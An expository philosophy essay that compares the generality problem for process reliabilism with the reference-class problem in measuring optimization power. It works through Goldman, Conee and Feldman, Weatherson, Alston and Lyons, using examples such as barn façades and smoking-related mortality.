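# The generality problem for reliabilism and the reference-class problem in measuring optimization power

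## Reliability and optimization power as probabilities relative to a class

The generality problem is an objection to process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if and only if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. Every process fits many descriptions. Someone who reads a clock across a dim room is using her eyes, reading a dial, and reading a distant dial in poor light, and each of these processes produces true beliefs at a different rate. Unless we specify which description counts, reliabilism doesn't determine whether her belief is justified.

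The measurement of optimization power has a similar gap. Some writers on artificial intelligence use this quantity, expressed in bits, to describe how strongly a system steers the world towards some outcomes rather than others. The number of bits depends on which outcomes one counts, what one thinks would have happened without any steering, and where one draws the line between the system and its surroundings.

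Reliability is a probability, and optimization power is the logarithm of a probability. Each probability is relative to a class of cases, and both problems arise because it is hard to say which class is right.

### Process reliabilism

Alvin Goldman (1979) gave reliabilism its standard form in *What Is Justified Belief?*. He wanted to state the conditions for justified belief in non-epistemic terms, meaning terms that do not already evaluate how well someone believes. He therefore barred "justified", "warranted", "knows that" and even "sees that" from the basic principles, but allowed "believes that", "is true" and "causes". He barred "is probable" where it means that the evidence supports a claim, and allowed it where it means a frequency or a propensity (the tendency of a set-up to produce a certain result). His model was act-utilitarianism, on which an action is right if and only if it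 produces at least as much net happiness as any alternative, a condition that contains no moral terms.

This is why philosophers call reliabilism naturalistic. Justification is an evaluative status, and the theory explains it through psychology, causation and truth, which one can describe without first deciding what good believing is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the promise of such an explanation is one major reason for the theory's lasting interest. But if reliabilism needs a rule for choosing the right description of a process, that rule should be non-epistemic too. A rule such as "choose whichever description makes the justified beliefs come out justified" would rely on the notion of justification, which the theory is meant to explain.

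Goldman arrived at reliability by arguing that whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. Earlier accounts looked at the proposition believed, or at the believer's state of mind at the time. One of them counts a belief as justified if nobody could hold it and be wrong. Goldman's counterexample is a man called Nelson, who believes a very complicated truth of mathematics. Nobody can be mistaken in believing it, since a mathematical truth could not have been false, but Nelson's belief is not justified if he reached it by confused reasoning or a hasty guess.

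Goldman classed confused reasoning, wishful thinking, reliance on emotional attachment, hunches and guesswork, and hasty generalization as faulty ways of forming beliefs. He classed ordinary perception, memory, sound reasoning and introspection as good ones. The faulty processes produce false beliefs a large share of the time, while the beliefs that perception and memory produce are generally true. More reliable processes also seem to give beliefs more justification. A hiker who watches a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief about what it is than one who glimpses it from far away, and close, unhurried looks are also right more often.

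His first attempt at a principle was simply that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable cognitive process. This asks too much of reasoning and memory. Good reasoning from false premises will often end in a falsehood, and memory cannot turn an old mistake into a truth. Goldman therefore introduced conditional reliability: a process has it when a sufficient share of its output beliefs are true, given that its input beliefs are true. The revised account has a clause for each situation:

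- If a process takes no beliefs as input, as he supposed of perception, its output is justified when the process is reliable.
- If a process does take beliefs as input, its output is justified when the process is conditionally reliable and the input beliefs are themselves justified.

A belief is thus justified by the history of reliable processes that produced it, so someone who has long forgotten the evidence for a belief may still be justified in holding it. Later in the paper, Goldman added an exception for people who ignore good evidence against their beliefs. Someone with excellent reason to distrust their memory is not justified in relying on it, even if it is in fact reliable.

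### Tokens, types and truth-ratios

Suppose a woman glances at her desk on Monday morning, her visual system processes the light reaching her eyes, and she comes to believe that there is a computer in front of her. This particular sequence of events is a process token. One can ask whether the belief it produced is true, but it makes no sense to ask how often the token produces true beliefs, because it happens only once.

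A process type is a repeatable kind of belief formation, such as seeing, of which her glance is one instance among billions. Types do have track records. Goldman made the point himself: only types have statistical properties such as producing truth 80% of the time, and reliability is a property of that sort. The quantity in question is the truth-ratio of a type T, the share of true beliefs among those that T produces over a stated range of situations:

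truth-ratio of T = (true beliefs that T produces) ÷ (all beliefs that T produces) = P(a belief is true, given that T produced it)

Some writers instead describe reliability in terms of the ratio of true to false beliefs, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* mentions a high ratio of this kind. A truth-ratio of 0.8, in the sense used here, means four true beliefs for every false one.

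Goldman deliberately left two things about this number vague, because he thought the ordinary notion of justification is vague in the same places. The first is the threshold, which need not be 1, since a justified belief can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article adds that it must presumably be well above 0.5, since tossing a fair coin to answer yes-or-no questions already achieves 0.5. The second is the range of situations, which might include only what happens in the actual long run, or also situations that never arise but closely resemble the actual world. Goldman thought that people usually expect both ranges to give the same result and so never choose between them.

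A token gets its rating from a type, but it belongs to many types at once. A summary of the problem on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists three for the belief about the computer: visual perception, visual perception under favourable conditions, and visual perception under favourable conditions at this exact place and time. Favourable conditions raise the truth-ratio. Adding the exact place and time may leave a type with only one belief, a true one, and so a perfect truth-ratio. The woman's belief therefore comes out as moderately, highly or perfectly justified depending on the type chosen, although nothing about her or the computer has changed. Goldman called the choice of generality a critical problem for his analysis and admitted that he had no precise rule for it. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman later developed the problem into a full argument against reliabilism.

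It is also unclear where a process begins. The distance between the goat and the hiker affects how often such beliefs are true, but it could be part of the process or only part of the circumstances in which the process runs. Goldman decided, "with some hesitation", to count only events inside the nervous system, because justification seemed to him to depend on how well a person handles the stimulation that reaches her.

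### Optimization power

In *Optimization*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a way to measure an ability that minds share with natural selection, that of producing arrangements of matter that would almost never arise by chance. His example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of those atoms would drive, and most of those would serve a human user less well than the Corolla does.

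The calculation starts from an outcome space, the set of possible results, and a preference ordering, which ranks those results from worse to better. Take the result that the system achieved and collect every outcome that ranks at least as high. Then work out what share of the whole space they make up. With finitely many outcomes one can simply count; otherwise one needs a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to regions of the space. The smaller the share, the smaller the target that the system has hit. Taking a logarithm turns the share into bits:

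OP(x) = −log₂ P(outcome at least as good as x)

Here x is the achieved result, and P is the baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome had the system not optimized.

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes, all equally likely under the baseline, and the system brings about the second best. Only that outcome and the best one are at least as good as the outcome achieved. Their joint probability is 2/8, or 1/4, and −log₂(1/4) = 2, so the system scores 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits, the fourth best 1 bit, and the worst 0 bits, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Each additional bit halves the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. At 20 bits that probability is about one in a million, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. Yudkowsky chose logarithms because the raw numbers quickly become unwieldy. For example,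 one would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

In a second 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky described optimization power as the improbability of the result "in the absence of optimization". This agrees with counting outcomes only if each outcome would have been equally likely without the optimizer. That is a fair assumption for a box of shuffled letters but not for most of the world, where somebody has to supply the probabilities.

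Measuring optimization power also requires a preference ordering. Yudkowsky proposed inferring the ordering from part of the evidence and then checking whether it helps predict the rest. If a coin always lands heads, the hypothesis that it is pursuing heads adds no predictions to "it always lands heads", so there is no reason to treat the coin as an optimizer. Treating a chess program as an optimizer does help, because an observer who cannot predict its moves can still predict that it will win.

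The score does not measure effort, so a search that tries every possibility and keeps the best one gets the highest possible score, even if it takes a billion years. Yudkowsky reserved the word "intelligence" for optimization that uses resources efficiently.

The score also doesn't directly measure how likely it is that an optimizer was at work, although Yudkowsky took highly optimized results as strong evidence for one. A reader's comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* gives a counterexample. Suppose we know that any optimizer nearby would achieve at least 100 bits, and we observe a result worth 10 bits. A result at least this good would occur only once in 1,024 times without optimization, but an optimizer would never produce one this poor, so the observation is evidence against an optimizer. The objection is sound, because the bits measure only how rare a result at least this good is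 under the baseline. To infer that an optimizer was present, we also need to know what optimizers tend to achieve.

An achieved outcome, like a process token, has a probability only relative to a class. A particular Corolla is extremely improbable among all arrangements of its atoms, but much less so among working vehicles.

### The reference-class problem

The difficulty is also familiar in insurance and medicine, for example when estimating the chance that a 70-year-old Black American woman who smokes will reach 80.

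Woloshin, Landsman and colleagues (2023), in *Updating the Know Your Chances Website to Include Smoking Status*, estimated such chances from United States death records and surveys of smoking. Black women of 70 who smoked had a 44.4% chance of dying within ten years, and so a 55.6% chance of reaching 80. For those who had never smoked, the chance of reaching 80 was 79.6%. If we go by her age and ignore the smoking, the chance lies between these figures, because women of 70 include smokers, former smokers and women who never smoked. If we go by the smoking and ignore her age, we might use the estimate by Jha and colleagues (2013), in *21st-Century Hazards of Smoking and Benefits of Cessation in the United States*, that a woman who smokes has a 38% chance of surviving from 25 to 79, against 70% for one who has never smoked. The comparison between the studies is rough, because they used different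 samples and their end points are a year apart. But we should expect a lower figure for a smoker of 25, since she still has to survive the 45 years that a smoker of 70 has already survived.

These figures do not contradict one another. Each is an estimate for a reference class, the set of cases relative to which someone states a probability or frequency, and the woman belongs to every class that includes smokers. The reference-class problem is to say which figure, if any, gives *her* chance. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects other interpretations of probability as well as those that treat probabilities as frequencies.

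Using the narrowest available class helps up to a point. Woloshin and colleagues give a 60-year-old White man a 14.5% chance of dying within ten years when smoking is ignored, but 27.3% if he smokes and 9.7% if he never has. A doctor who quotes 14.5% to a smoker is misleading him. But there is no natural place to stop narrowing the class. Among current smokers aged 60, the ten-year risk is 36.5% for Black men, 27.3% for White men, 25.6% for Black women and 18.5% for White women. We could also divide people by income, diet, home town and the health of both parents, but we would run out of data long before that. So few people under 40 died in the survey sample that the researchers assumed smoking made no difference to death rates below that age. If we kept narrowing, we would reach a class with one member, in which the frequency of survival to 80 is 0 or 1, and nobody can tell which until that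 person reaches 80 or dies.

The rate for a broad class is the average of the rates for the narrower classes that make it up, weighted by their size. Woloshin and colleagues used this equation to split the published death rates into rates for current smokers, former smokers and people who never smoked. Similarly, the truth-ratio of seeing is the average of the truth-ratios of seeing in good light and in bad light, weighted by how many visual beliefs people form in each. A broad type can therefore have a fairly high truth-ratio even though some of the beliefs in it come from conditions in which eyesight is hardly better than guessing.

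Reliabilism closely matches the example of the woman of 70, with a belief in place of the woman, a process type in place of "smokers of 70", and "is true" in place of "reaches 80". Optimization power matches it a little less closely, because its class consists of possible outcomes and their baseline probabilities, and there is usually no table of recorded cases to consult. In all three cases, we need to know what fixes the class before we can determine the woman's chance, the reliability behind a belief or the bits behind an outcome.

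## How the description of a process settles its reliability

Smith has good eyesight and knows the common trees. One sunny afternoon she looks out of a window, clearly sees a maple, and comes to believe there is a maple near the house. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, use this ordinary case to argue that reliabilism implies nothing about her belief until someone specifies which process type counts.

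Her belief is clearly justified, so a reliabilist needs the process behind it to be reliable. The process token has no track record. Bishop (2009) points out in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* that rating the token by its single result would make it perfectly reliable if the belief is true and perfectly unreliable if it is false. Reliabilism would then count every lucky guess as justified and every careful mistake as unjustified.

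So the rating has to come from a process type. Smith's process belongs to all of these, which come from Conee and Feldman's list:

- forming a belief by sight
- coming to believe that a maple is nearby because of a retinal image with certain exact features
- classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves
- naming the species of a tree that stands behind a solid obstruction

The last of these fits Smith's case, though it sounds like a trick, because a window pane is solid and stands between Smith and the tree. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) adds the types of vision on a Tuesday afternoon and of forming a belief about a maple by sight while wearing clean Converse shoes. The list is endless because a process belongs to as many types as it has properties.

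Conee and Feldman say that these types differ widely in reliability, but they give no percentages. The figures below are invented, and so is the rule that a type justifies the beliefs it produces only if at least 90% of them are true.

| Description of Smith's process | Truth-ratio (invented) | Is her belief justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying something by sight | 80% | No |
| Trained judgment from leaf shape | 95% | Yes |
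| Naming a tree behind a solid obstruction | 6% | No |

All three descriptions are true of Smith. The 6% is low because most solid obstructions are opaque. If 100 people each name a tree behind a solid obstruction, 96 might face a wall and two of those might guess correctly. The other four might look through glass and all be right, making six true beliefs in 100. If we change the description to "naming a tree behind glass", the truth-ratio rises to 100%. Changing the threshold doesn't help. At 75%, the first description would also pass, but the third would still fail.

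The problem is easy to miss because one description usually comes to mind and seems to pick out *the* process. In *Reliability and Justification*, Feldman (1985) suspected that this explains part of reliabilism's appeal. In a passage that Bishop quotes, he observes that we can first decide whether a belief is justified and then describe the process so that the theory agrees. Critics can cheat in the same way, by picking a description on which the theory gives an absurd result.

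### Types that are too narrow or too broad

If "sight" is too crude, we could add detail. Feldman identified one problem for types with too much detail and another for types with too little.

If we specify this maple, this window, this light and the exact minute, only one process token fits the description, and the type has a truth-ratio of 1/1. If the tree had been a convincing plastic copy, an equally detailed description would have picked out a type with a truth-ratio of 0/1. This is the single-case problem. The type's reliability is again just the truth or falsity of one belief, so moving from tokens to types gains us nothing.

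The trouble starts before a type is narrowed to a single instance. Suppose a type is narrow enough to allow only one belief as its output, although many people hold that belief. If the belief is a mathematical truth, every such type is perfectly reliable, including the type for the confused reasoning of Goldman's Nelson. Conee and Feldman point out that the same goes for beliefs that make themselves true, such as the belief that someone believes something.

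Broad types have the opposite fault, known as the no-distinction problem. "Sight" covers both Smith's unhurried look at the maple and someone else's glimpse of a shape at dusk. Suppose people make half of their visual classifications in good conditions, where they are right 95% of the time, and half in poor conditions, where they are right 65% of the time. The type then has a truth-ratio of 80%, and both beliefs get that rating. Any threshold for justification will therefore count both beliefs as justified or neither, although Smith's is plainly the better one.

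Many everyday names for ways of forming beliefs cover both reliable and unreliable cases. Goldman gave brief and hasty scanning as an example of a poor process, but as Conee and Feldman note, a hasty glance is enough to tell that there is a tree in the back garden. It is not enough to tell how many leaves the tree has.

Even a type of intermediate breadth can produce beliefs that are not all equally justified. Conee and Feldman give the fairly specific example of classifying by species, on the basis of sight, a close, opaque and unobstructed object in bright sunlight. Some of the people who do this know how the species looks from that angle and others don't. Some are drunk, some are upset, and some expect a visual trick. We could write each of these conditions into the type, but that would move us back toward the single case.

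In another of Feldman's examples, someone looks at a distant hill and comes to believe both that there is an animal on it and that the animal is a mountain goat. The first belief may well be better justified than the second, but the light, the distance and the eyesight are the same for both, so no description of the circumstances could distinguish them. The type would also have to reflect what the person believes. Sorting beliefs by how general they are would not be enough, because "that is a giraffe" and "that is a crocodile" both classify an animal by species, but ordinary observers recognise a nearby giraffe at once and easily confuse crocodiles with alligators.

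The right amount of detail therefore seems to vary from one belief to another. A reliabilist who accepts this needs a rule for how it varies.

### What a solution would have to do

Conee and Feldman require such a rule to be principled, to give defensible verdicts, and to remain true to the spirit of reliabilism.

A principled rule picks out the relevant type on some general ground. Conee and Feldman explain why this matters by comparing reliabilism with the claim that a horse wins a race because it is "the suitable type" of horse. A pundit could wait for each result and then name some feature of the winner, such as stamina in one race and acceleration in the next. He would never be wrong, but he wouldn't have told us what makes horses win. A reliabilist is in the same position if she chooses "leaf-shape judgment" for Smith because Smith's belief is obviously justified, and "hasty glance"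 for somebody else because that person's belief obviously isn't. She has used her opinions about justification to choose the types, so the types cannot explain why those opinions are right.

Bishop's example shows how easily one can find a reliable type for a bad belief. From noon until 4:55, Paula balances her chequebook, which takes a few thousand simple calculations. She spends the next five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. If she gets 2,970 of 3,000 calculations right and then forms ten optimistic beliefs, all false, the type "processes that produced Paula's beliefs between noon and five" has a truth-ratio of 2,970/3,010, or 98.7%. If she were free to choose that type, even her optimistic beliefs would be justified.

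Frederick Schmitt, a reliabilist, argued that the theory can do without a general rule. He proposed five constraints, among them that relevant types are salient, that they belong to folk psychology (our everyday ways of describing minds), and that tokens of the same type are alike in themselves. For the rest, he relied on our intuitions about which processes are relevant. Conee and Feldman object that Schmitt gives the constraints different weights in different cases, and that anyone with so much freedom could get the right verdicts out of anything, even the duration of the process, the energy it consumes and its cause's distance from the centre of the earth. They also doubt that we have the intuitions Schmitt describes, because "relevant type" is a technical term of reliabilism. Our intuitions are about whether poor light or a lack of attention makes a belief less justified, and reliabilism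 is supposed to explain those intuitions.

I think the objection is right about Schmitt's weights, but a defender of reliabilism might still ask why there has to be exactly one relevant type. Goldman raises this doubt with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots, using roughly the same technique each time. He can't describe the technique in any detail, but he can still conclude that she uses some fairly reliable process. That seems correct, but his figure still depends on how he grouped the shots, even though he doesn't need to describe that class precisely. He grouped them by player and rough technique, and he might have got a different figure if he had counted only the shots she took when tired.

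Conee and Feldman demand a principled rule, but they allow it to be vague and context-dependent, since claims about justification may be both. The rule has to specify a type only where there is a definite fact about whether the belief is justified.

The rule "always use the broadest type" is principled but useless, because it would give every belief the truth-ratio of belief formation in general, making all beliefs equally justified. Conee and Feldman therefore require the reliability of the chosen types to correspond plausibly to how well justified the beliefs are.

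The condition about the spirit of reliabilism excludes rules that reach good verdicts by means other than reliability. Consider a theory with only two relevant types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". If beliefs of the first type are mostly true and those of the second are not, the theory will classify most beliefs sensibly. But its verdicts depend on deciding whether the evidence is adequate, which is an epistemic question of the kind that Goldman barred from his basic principles. Conee and Feldman regard the theory as evidentialism, the view that justification depends on the believer's evidence, restated in reliabilist terms.

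Some reliabilists might accept a milder version of that result. Beddor, for one, thinks the most promising theories combine reliabilism with parts of evidentialism. Such a theory could use evidence to help choose the process type, as long as reliability still affected the verdict.

Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". They base this on rejecting the proposals they knew of, which drew on common sense, science or context, so a better proposal could overturn their conclusion. Philosophers have kept looking for the relevant type: Alston, Beebe and Lyons in psychology, Heller in the context of the person making the judgment, and Comesaña in the believer's evidence.

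### The range of situations

Even if we agreed on the type, we couldn't calculate its truth-ratio without knowing which situations to count. The best-known illustration is a traveller who sees a real barn from the road and believes it is a barn, unaware that the area is full of façades that look exactly like barns from where he is. Robert Brandom, in *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism* (1998), placed the traveller in a series of nested regions with different shares of real barns.

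Suppose the county contains 1,000 structures that look like barns, of which 100 are real barns. The rest of the state has 9,000 more, all real, and the rest of the country has another 81,000, all façades.

| Region | Real barns | Façades | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| County | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| State, including the county | 9,100 | 900 | 91% |
| Country, including the state | 9,100 | 81,900 | 10% |

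The traveller takes everything that looks like a barn to be one. If he is equally likely to look at any of these structures, his truth-ratio in each region is the share of them that are real barns. With a threshold of 90%, he is unreliable in the county, reliable in the state and unreliable again in the country. If the rest of the continent had 819,000 real barns and no façades, his truth-ratio across the whole continent would go back up to 91%, and he would be reliable again.

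The traveller, the barn in front of him and the process type are the same throughout. He judges from the road that something is a barn because it looks like one. Each percentage is an objective fact about a region, but he is in the county, the state and the country at once, and Brandom argued that the facts do not determine which of these regions matters.

One option that Beddor describes is to count only situations close to the believer's own. This gives us a reason to choose the county, because its façades are the ones the traveller could most easily have looked at instead. But how close the next county is depends on how he gets around. Someone on foot might never have left this one, while someone driving across the state could easily have stopped elsewhere. Beddor's other option is to count only conditions that are normal for the process, and then we have to decide whether façades are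 normal.

The example began as a puzzle about knowledge. Many philosophers say that the traveller in the county doesn't *know* that he is looking at a barn, even though he is justified in believing it. One could try to respect both judgments by measuring reliability across the county for knowledge and across the state for justification, but each choice would need its own defence.

Conee and Feldman adopt a definition from Alston, on which a type of process is reliable if the beliefs it produces would mostly be true across many different situations of the kind that "we typically encounter". They use it only for the sake of argument, and list several difficulties with it in a note. It is unclear whether "we" are human beings or all sentient creatures, whether tiredness and drunkenness are typical, and whether perception during space travel would remain atypical if it became common. Some people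 may also be especially perceptive in rare emergencies, so leaving emergencies out might mean calling their justified beliefs unreliable.

The choice of range matters even more when the believer's whole world is unlike ours. If an evil demon gave people experiences just like ours, but the objects they seemed to see didn't exist, their perceptual beliefs would be false, even though the same processes usually produce true beliefs in our world. Many philosophers find it hard to deny that these people would be as justified as we are, since everything would seem the same to them. We can respect that judgment if we measure reliability over situations typical of our world, but not if we measure it over situations in theirs.

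The period over which we measure reliability also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Frise's example that weather forecasts have improved, so believing them is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago. To give this process a single truth-ratio, we have to decide whether to count old forecasts as well as recent ones.

The choice of range is partly interchangeable with the choice of type. We can say that the traveller's process has a truth-ratio of 10% in the county, or we can define a narrower type, "judging that something in this county is a barn because it looks like one", which has a truth-ratio of 10% wherever we count. Prohibiting the narrow type would therefore achieve very little if we could still choose the range freely.

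### Where the process begins

So far we have assumed that we know which process token produced the belief. Weatherson, in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, argues that this isn't settled either. To get from a belief to a truth-ratio, a reliabilist needs two mappings:

1. from the belief to the process token that produced it
2. from that process token to a process type

Conee and Feldman point out that one process token belongs to many types. Weatherson adds that one belief corresponds to many tokens, because processes of different lengths can end at the same moment.

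Weatherson gives the example of a trip from Michigan to a friend's apartment in New York. His last step completes a walk from the subway station, a trip by public transport from the airport, and the whole journey from Michigan. Suppose he finds his way on foot 99 times out of 100, but catches his flight only 60 times out of 100. Then the walk is reliable but the whole journey isn't, and whether he arrived by a reliable process has no answer until we specify where the process began. He worries that it is equally confused to speak of the reliability of the process that produced a belief. This difficulty would remain even if every process token belonged to only one type.

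Talking about mechanisms instead of processes raises a similar question about spatial boundaries. For a visual judgment that depends only on telling black from white, Conee and Feldman ask whether the mechanism is the whole visual system, the part sensitive to black and white, or only the portion of that part active at the time.

In some cases the conflict between a long process and a short one is easy to resolve. Suppose an astrologer tells me that Napoleon Bonaparte will win the 2013 US presidential election. I believe it, and deduce that there will be a US presidential election in 2013. Deduction is normally an excellent way to form beliefs, but drawing conclusions from astrology is not. Weatherson says we should describe my last step as deducing something from a belief that an unreliable process produced, which is itself an unreliable type of process. My conclusion is also unjustified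 on Goldman's own theory, because reasoning justifies a conclusion on that theory only if the input beliefs are justified, and mine was not.

Weatherson's main case is harder, since each input belief appears to be justified. A woman trusts a measuring device that is in fact highly reliable, although she has no evidence that it is. She sees a reading on it and goes through three steps:

1. She comes to believe that the device gives this reading.
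2. She comes to believe that the reading is correct, because the device gives it.
3. She puts the two beliefs together and concludes that the device was accurate on this occasion.

Each step seems reliable, so her conclusion should be justified. But she has only looked at the device and trusted it, which doesn't test whether it works. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. If she did it many times, she could conclude that the device is reliable in general without ever comparing it with anything else.

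Hilary Kornblith proposed that reliabilists look at the whole sequence, which he considers unreliable. Weatherson agrees that a reliabilist ought to say this, but it leads to a contradiction. The woman's conclusion results from both a reliable process, the deduction in the third step, and an unreliable one, the whole sequence. If reliable processes make beliefs justified and unreliable ones make them unjustified, her belief is both justified and unjustified.

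The whole sequence is reliable if the process type is "judging this device by trusting it". The device is nearly always right, so someone who uses it in this way and concludes that it was accurate will nearly always be right too. But Kornblith has in mind the broader type of judging whether a machine is accurate by looking at it and trusting it. People who do this will approve of every machine, including the broken ones, so if 70% of the readings they look at are correct, only 70% of their conclusions are true. Weatherson accepts that Kornblith's classification is the best one, but he needs it to get his contradiction, so the case depends on the choice of type as well as on where the process begins.

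If the whole sequence is unreliable, a reliabilist can avoid the contradiction only by saying that the woman's final deduction is unreliable too. Weatherson sees three obstacles to this. First, it would restrict what people can learn by deduction from what they already know, and such restrictions are hard to motivate. Second, the restriction would have to be broad, because the woman could also deduce from the same two beliefs that either the device was accurate or it will snow tomorrow. That conclusion seems no better supported, although it isn't simply about the device. Third, the reliabilist would need a natural process type that makes the final deduction unreliable, but "deduction from premises that reliable processes produced" already seems to be a very natural description of it.

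Weatherson does not claim to have refuted reliabilism. But if he is right, a rule for choosing process types has to do more than assign one type to each token. When several processes end in the same belief, the rule must either select the one that determines whether the belief is justified or classify them so that the result is the same whichever is used.

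## Choosing the type by psychology or by statistics

Reliabilists want to explain justification in non-epistemic terms, so they might naturally ask whether some science already sorts belief-forming processes into types. Chemists classify ethanol by its molecules, not by the colour of its bottle. Perhaps psychologists can similarly classify the process behind Smith's belief about the maple.

### The function behind a belief

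In *How to Think about Reliability*, Alston (1995) argued that psychological facts determine the type of each process token. In his analogy, a person belongs to the class of objects weighing more than ten pounds and the class of objects that existed in the twentieth century, but being human is more fundamental to what that person is. Alston thought that each process token also belongs to something like a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature whether or not anyone finds it useful.

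To find it, Alston first narrowed the process to its last psychological step, which leads from an experience or from other beliefs to the new belief. Goldman had counted all the events inside the nervous system. The last step carries out a function, a rule that assigns an output to each input. When someone recognises a maple by sight, the input is the way the tree looks and the output is the belief that it is a maple. Certain shapes and colours affect the output. Other features, such as the tree's apparent size or the apparent roughness of its bark, could have been different without changing the belief. Which features matter is a fact about the person's mind, whether or not anybody knows it. For Alston, the relevant type consists of all belief formations that carry out the same function.

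These functions vary in breadth. Someone who infers "Jim will come" from "Jim will come if he is well" and "Jim is well" follows a rule of inference that applies to any topic. Alston also thought that a single function might produce all our beliefs about the colours of things we see. But he thought most perceptual functions were maximally specific, each leading from precisely defined features of an experience to one particular belief.

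That seems to invite the single-case problem, but Alston denied that a type with one instance must be perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. A new thermometer may be reliable before anyone has used it. Similarly, a process type is reliable if it *would* produce mostly true beliefs across a suitable range of cases, even if it only ever produces one belief. This is a good answer to the simplest form of the problem, but we still need to know which type to assess.

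Conee and Feldman accept that there is a fact about which features Smith responded to, but deny that it leaves only one function. If she went by leaf shape, she carried out all of these:

- a function from that exact leaf shape to the belief that a maple is nearby
- a function from a range of similar shapes to beliefs that a maple is nearby
- a function from many leaf shapes to beliefs about maples, oaks and elms
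- a function that also takes in cues from the other senses

Smith has each of these dispositions, and a single event manifests them all. Conee and Feldman compare this to a pot of water coming to a boil at sea level. We can describe that event with a function that gives the boiling point of water at sea-level pressure, one that gives it at any pressure, or one that gives the boiling point of any liquid at any pressure. All three descriptions are accurate, and physics gives us no reason to call only one of the functions real.

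We could break the tie by always choosing the most specific function, but Conee and Feldman object that this can rate numerology as highly as expertise. In their example, two people look at an elm leaf and conclude that the tree is an elm. Smith knows what elms look like. Jones has made up the idea that the magic number for elms is nine. He counts 54 notches along the edge of the leaf, divides by his "tree number", six, and gets nine. Suppose that only elms have leaves with this exact look. The most specific type for each person starts with that look and ends with the belief that the tree is an elm, so both types always lead to the truth and get the same rating. Treating reliability as a propensity doesn't help, because the look would still indicate elms in any normal range of cases.

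A reliabilist might answer that Jones relies on an unjustified belief about magic numbers, and that Goldman's theory requires input beliefs to be justified. Conee and Feldman agree that this belief seems to matter, but the rule of maximum specificity takes no account of it. They also give an example without a silly premise, in which the distinctive look of a beech prompts someone to believe, for no reason at all, that the tree is a beech. This belief is no better than a lucky guess, but the most specific type of the process that produced it is also perfectly reliable.

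Another way to choose the type is to use whichever one appears in the best psychological explanation of the belief. Ralph Baergen, a philosopher sympathetic to this approach, drew on a theory of vision by the neuroscientist David Marr. On this theory, people recognise an object by comparing a model of it with a mental catalogue that has separate levels for rough and fine categories. The beliefs "that is an animal" and "that is a mountain goat" would then come from different processes, and the rougher belief would be the more reliable. But the rougher belief is not always better justified. Conee and Feldman point out that someone may know at a glance that she is looking at a whale and be less well justified in believing that it is a mammal. They also doubt that each belief has a single best explanation, since how broad an explanation should be depends on its purpose.

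Hilary Kornblith looked to the study of animal behaviour instead. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), he argued that knowledge is a natural kind, which scientists study when they explain how animals cope with their environments. They appeal in these explanations to lasting capacities that reliably produce true beliefs. This gives reliabilists a reason, independent of prior opinions about justification, to ignore types like "vision on a Tuesday".

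It is less clear that it tells us how finely to describe a capacity. Suppose a bird lures foxes away from its nest. It can see, tell predators from harmless animals, and tell a fox approaching the nest from one passing by. Each capacity helps it survive, and each has its own error rate. A biologist could mention any of them, depending on what she wanted to explain, so the difficulty with the pot of water comes back.

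### Algorithms and parameters

In *Algorithm and Parameters* (2019), Lyons gives a more exact rule. He asks only which belief formations are of the same type, and sets aside the range of situations and the question of where a process begins.

Lyons's rule depends on algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures for getting from inputs to outputs. Suppose three people multiply 23 by 14 and get 322. One looks up the answer in a table, one adds 23 fourteen times, and one uses long multiplication. They compute the same function by different algorithms. Lyons argues that psychologists already classify processes in this way. Many of them think that we judge numbers up to three or four differently from larger ones, and that we recognise faces by a different process from the one we use for other objects, but nobody thinks that we use separate processes to recognise ukuleles and candles.

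Algorithms alone would give types that are too broad, since a person may reason by the same algorithm when drunk and when sober. Lyons therefore adds parameters, which are general psychological variables that systematically affect processing. His examples include mood, how someone divides her attention, and the contrast of the image on the retina. According to his rule, two process tokens belong to the same relevant type if and only if:

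1. the complete description of the algorithm is the same for both, and
2. every parameter has the same value in both.

A complete description breaks each step into smaller steps until it reaches operations that the brain carries out directly. If several psychological processes contributed to a belief, the relevant type includes the algorithm and parameter values of each.

This rule would be useless without some limit on what counts as an algorithm, because any procedure for recognising animals could be split into one for dogs and one for cats, and each of these could be split again. Lyons therefore requires an algorithm to match a unified mechanism. If no brain injury could destroy someone's ability to recognise dogs without also destroying her ability to recognise cats, the two abilities do not involve separate algorithms. Similarly, he admits as parameters only variables that figure in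 psychological laws. This presumably allows attention but excludes the day of the week. It also excludes a belief's truth, because that has no effect on the steps that produce the belief.

On this rule, none of Conee and Feldman's descriptions of Smith's process gives its relevant type. "Forming a belief by sight" is too broad. The descriptions that mention a particular retinal image or the shape of a leaf leave out the algorithm and include details of content that don't affect how she processes what she sees. "Naming a tree behind a solid obstruction" includes the window as if it were a psychological variable. A clean pane doesn't affect her processing, although frosted glass would, by degrading the image.

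Lyons replaces these descriptions with some form of visual recognition of natural objects, plus values for the image's contrast, the tree's size on her retina, how sharply she sees it, and how precise her stored templates for trees are. If she combines several cues, the weight she gives each is also a parameter. Nobody can yet write out this type in full, but we can tell that poor light would change some of the values and make her less reliable, and that the day of the week would not.

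The rule also helps with the earlier objections. Smith's dispositions to recognise maples, oaks and elms count as one process if she has a single mechanism for all of them, so we don't have to choose between the nested functions. Jones's numerology is a different algorithm from Smith's way of recognising elms. He counts, divides and consults his magic numbers, and he would usually be wrong if he did this with other trees.

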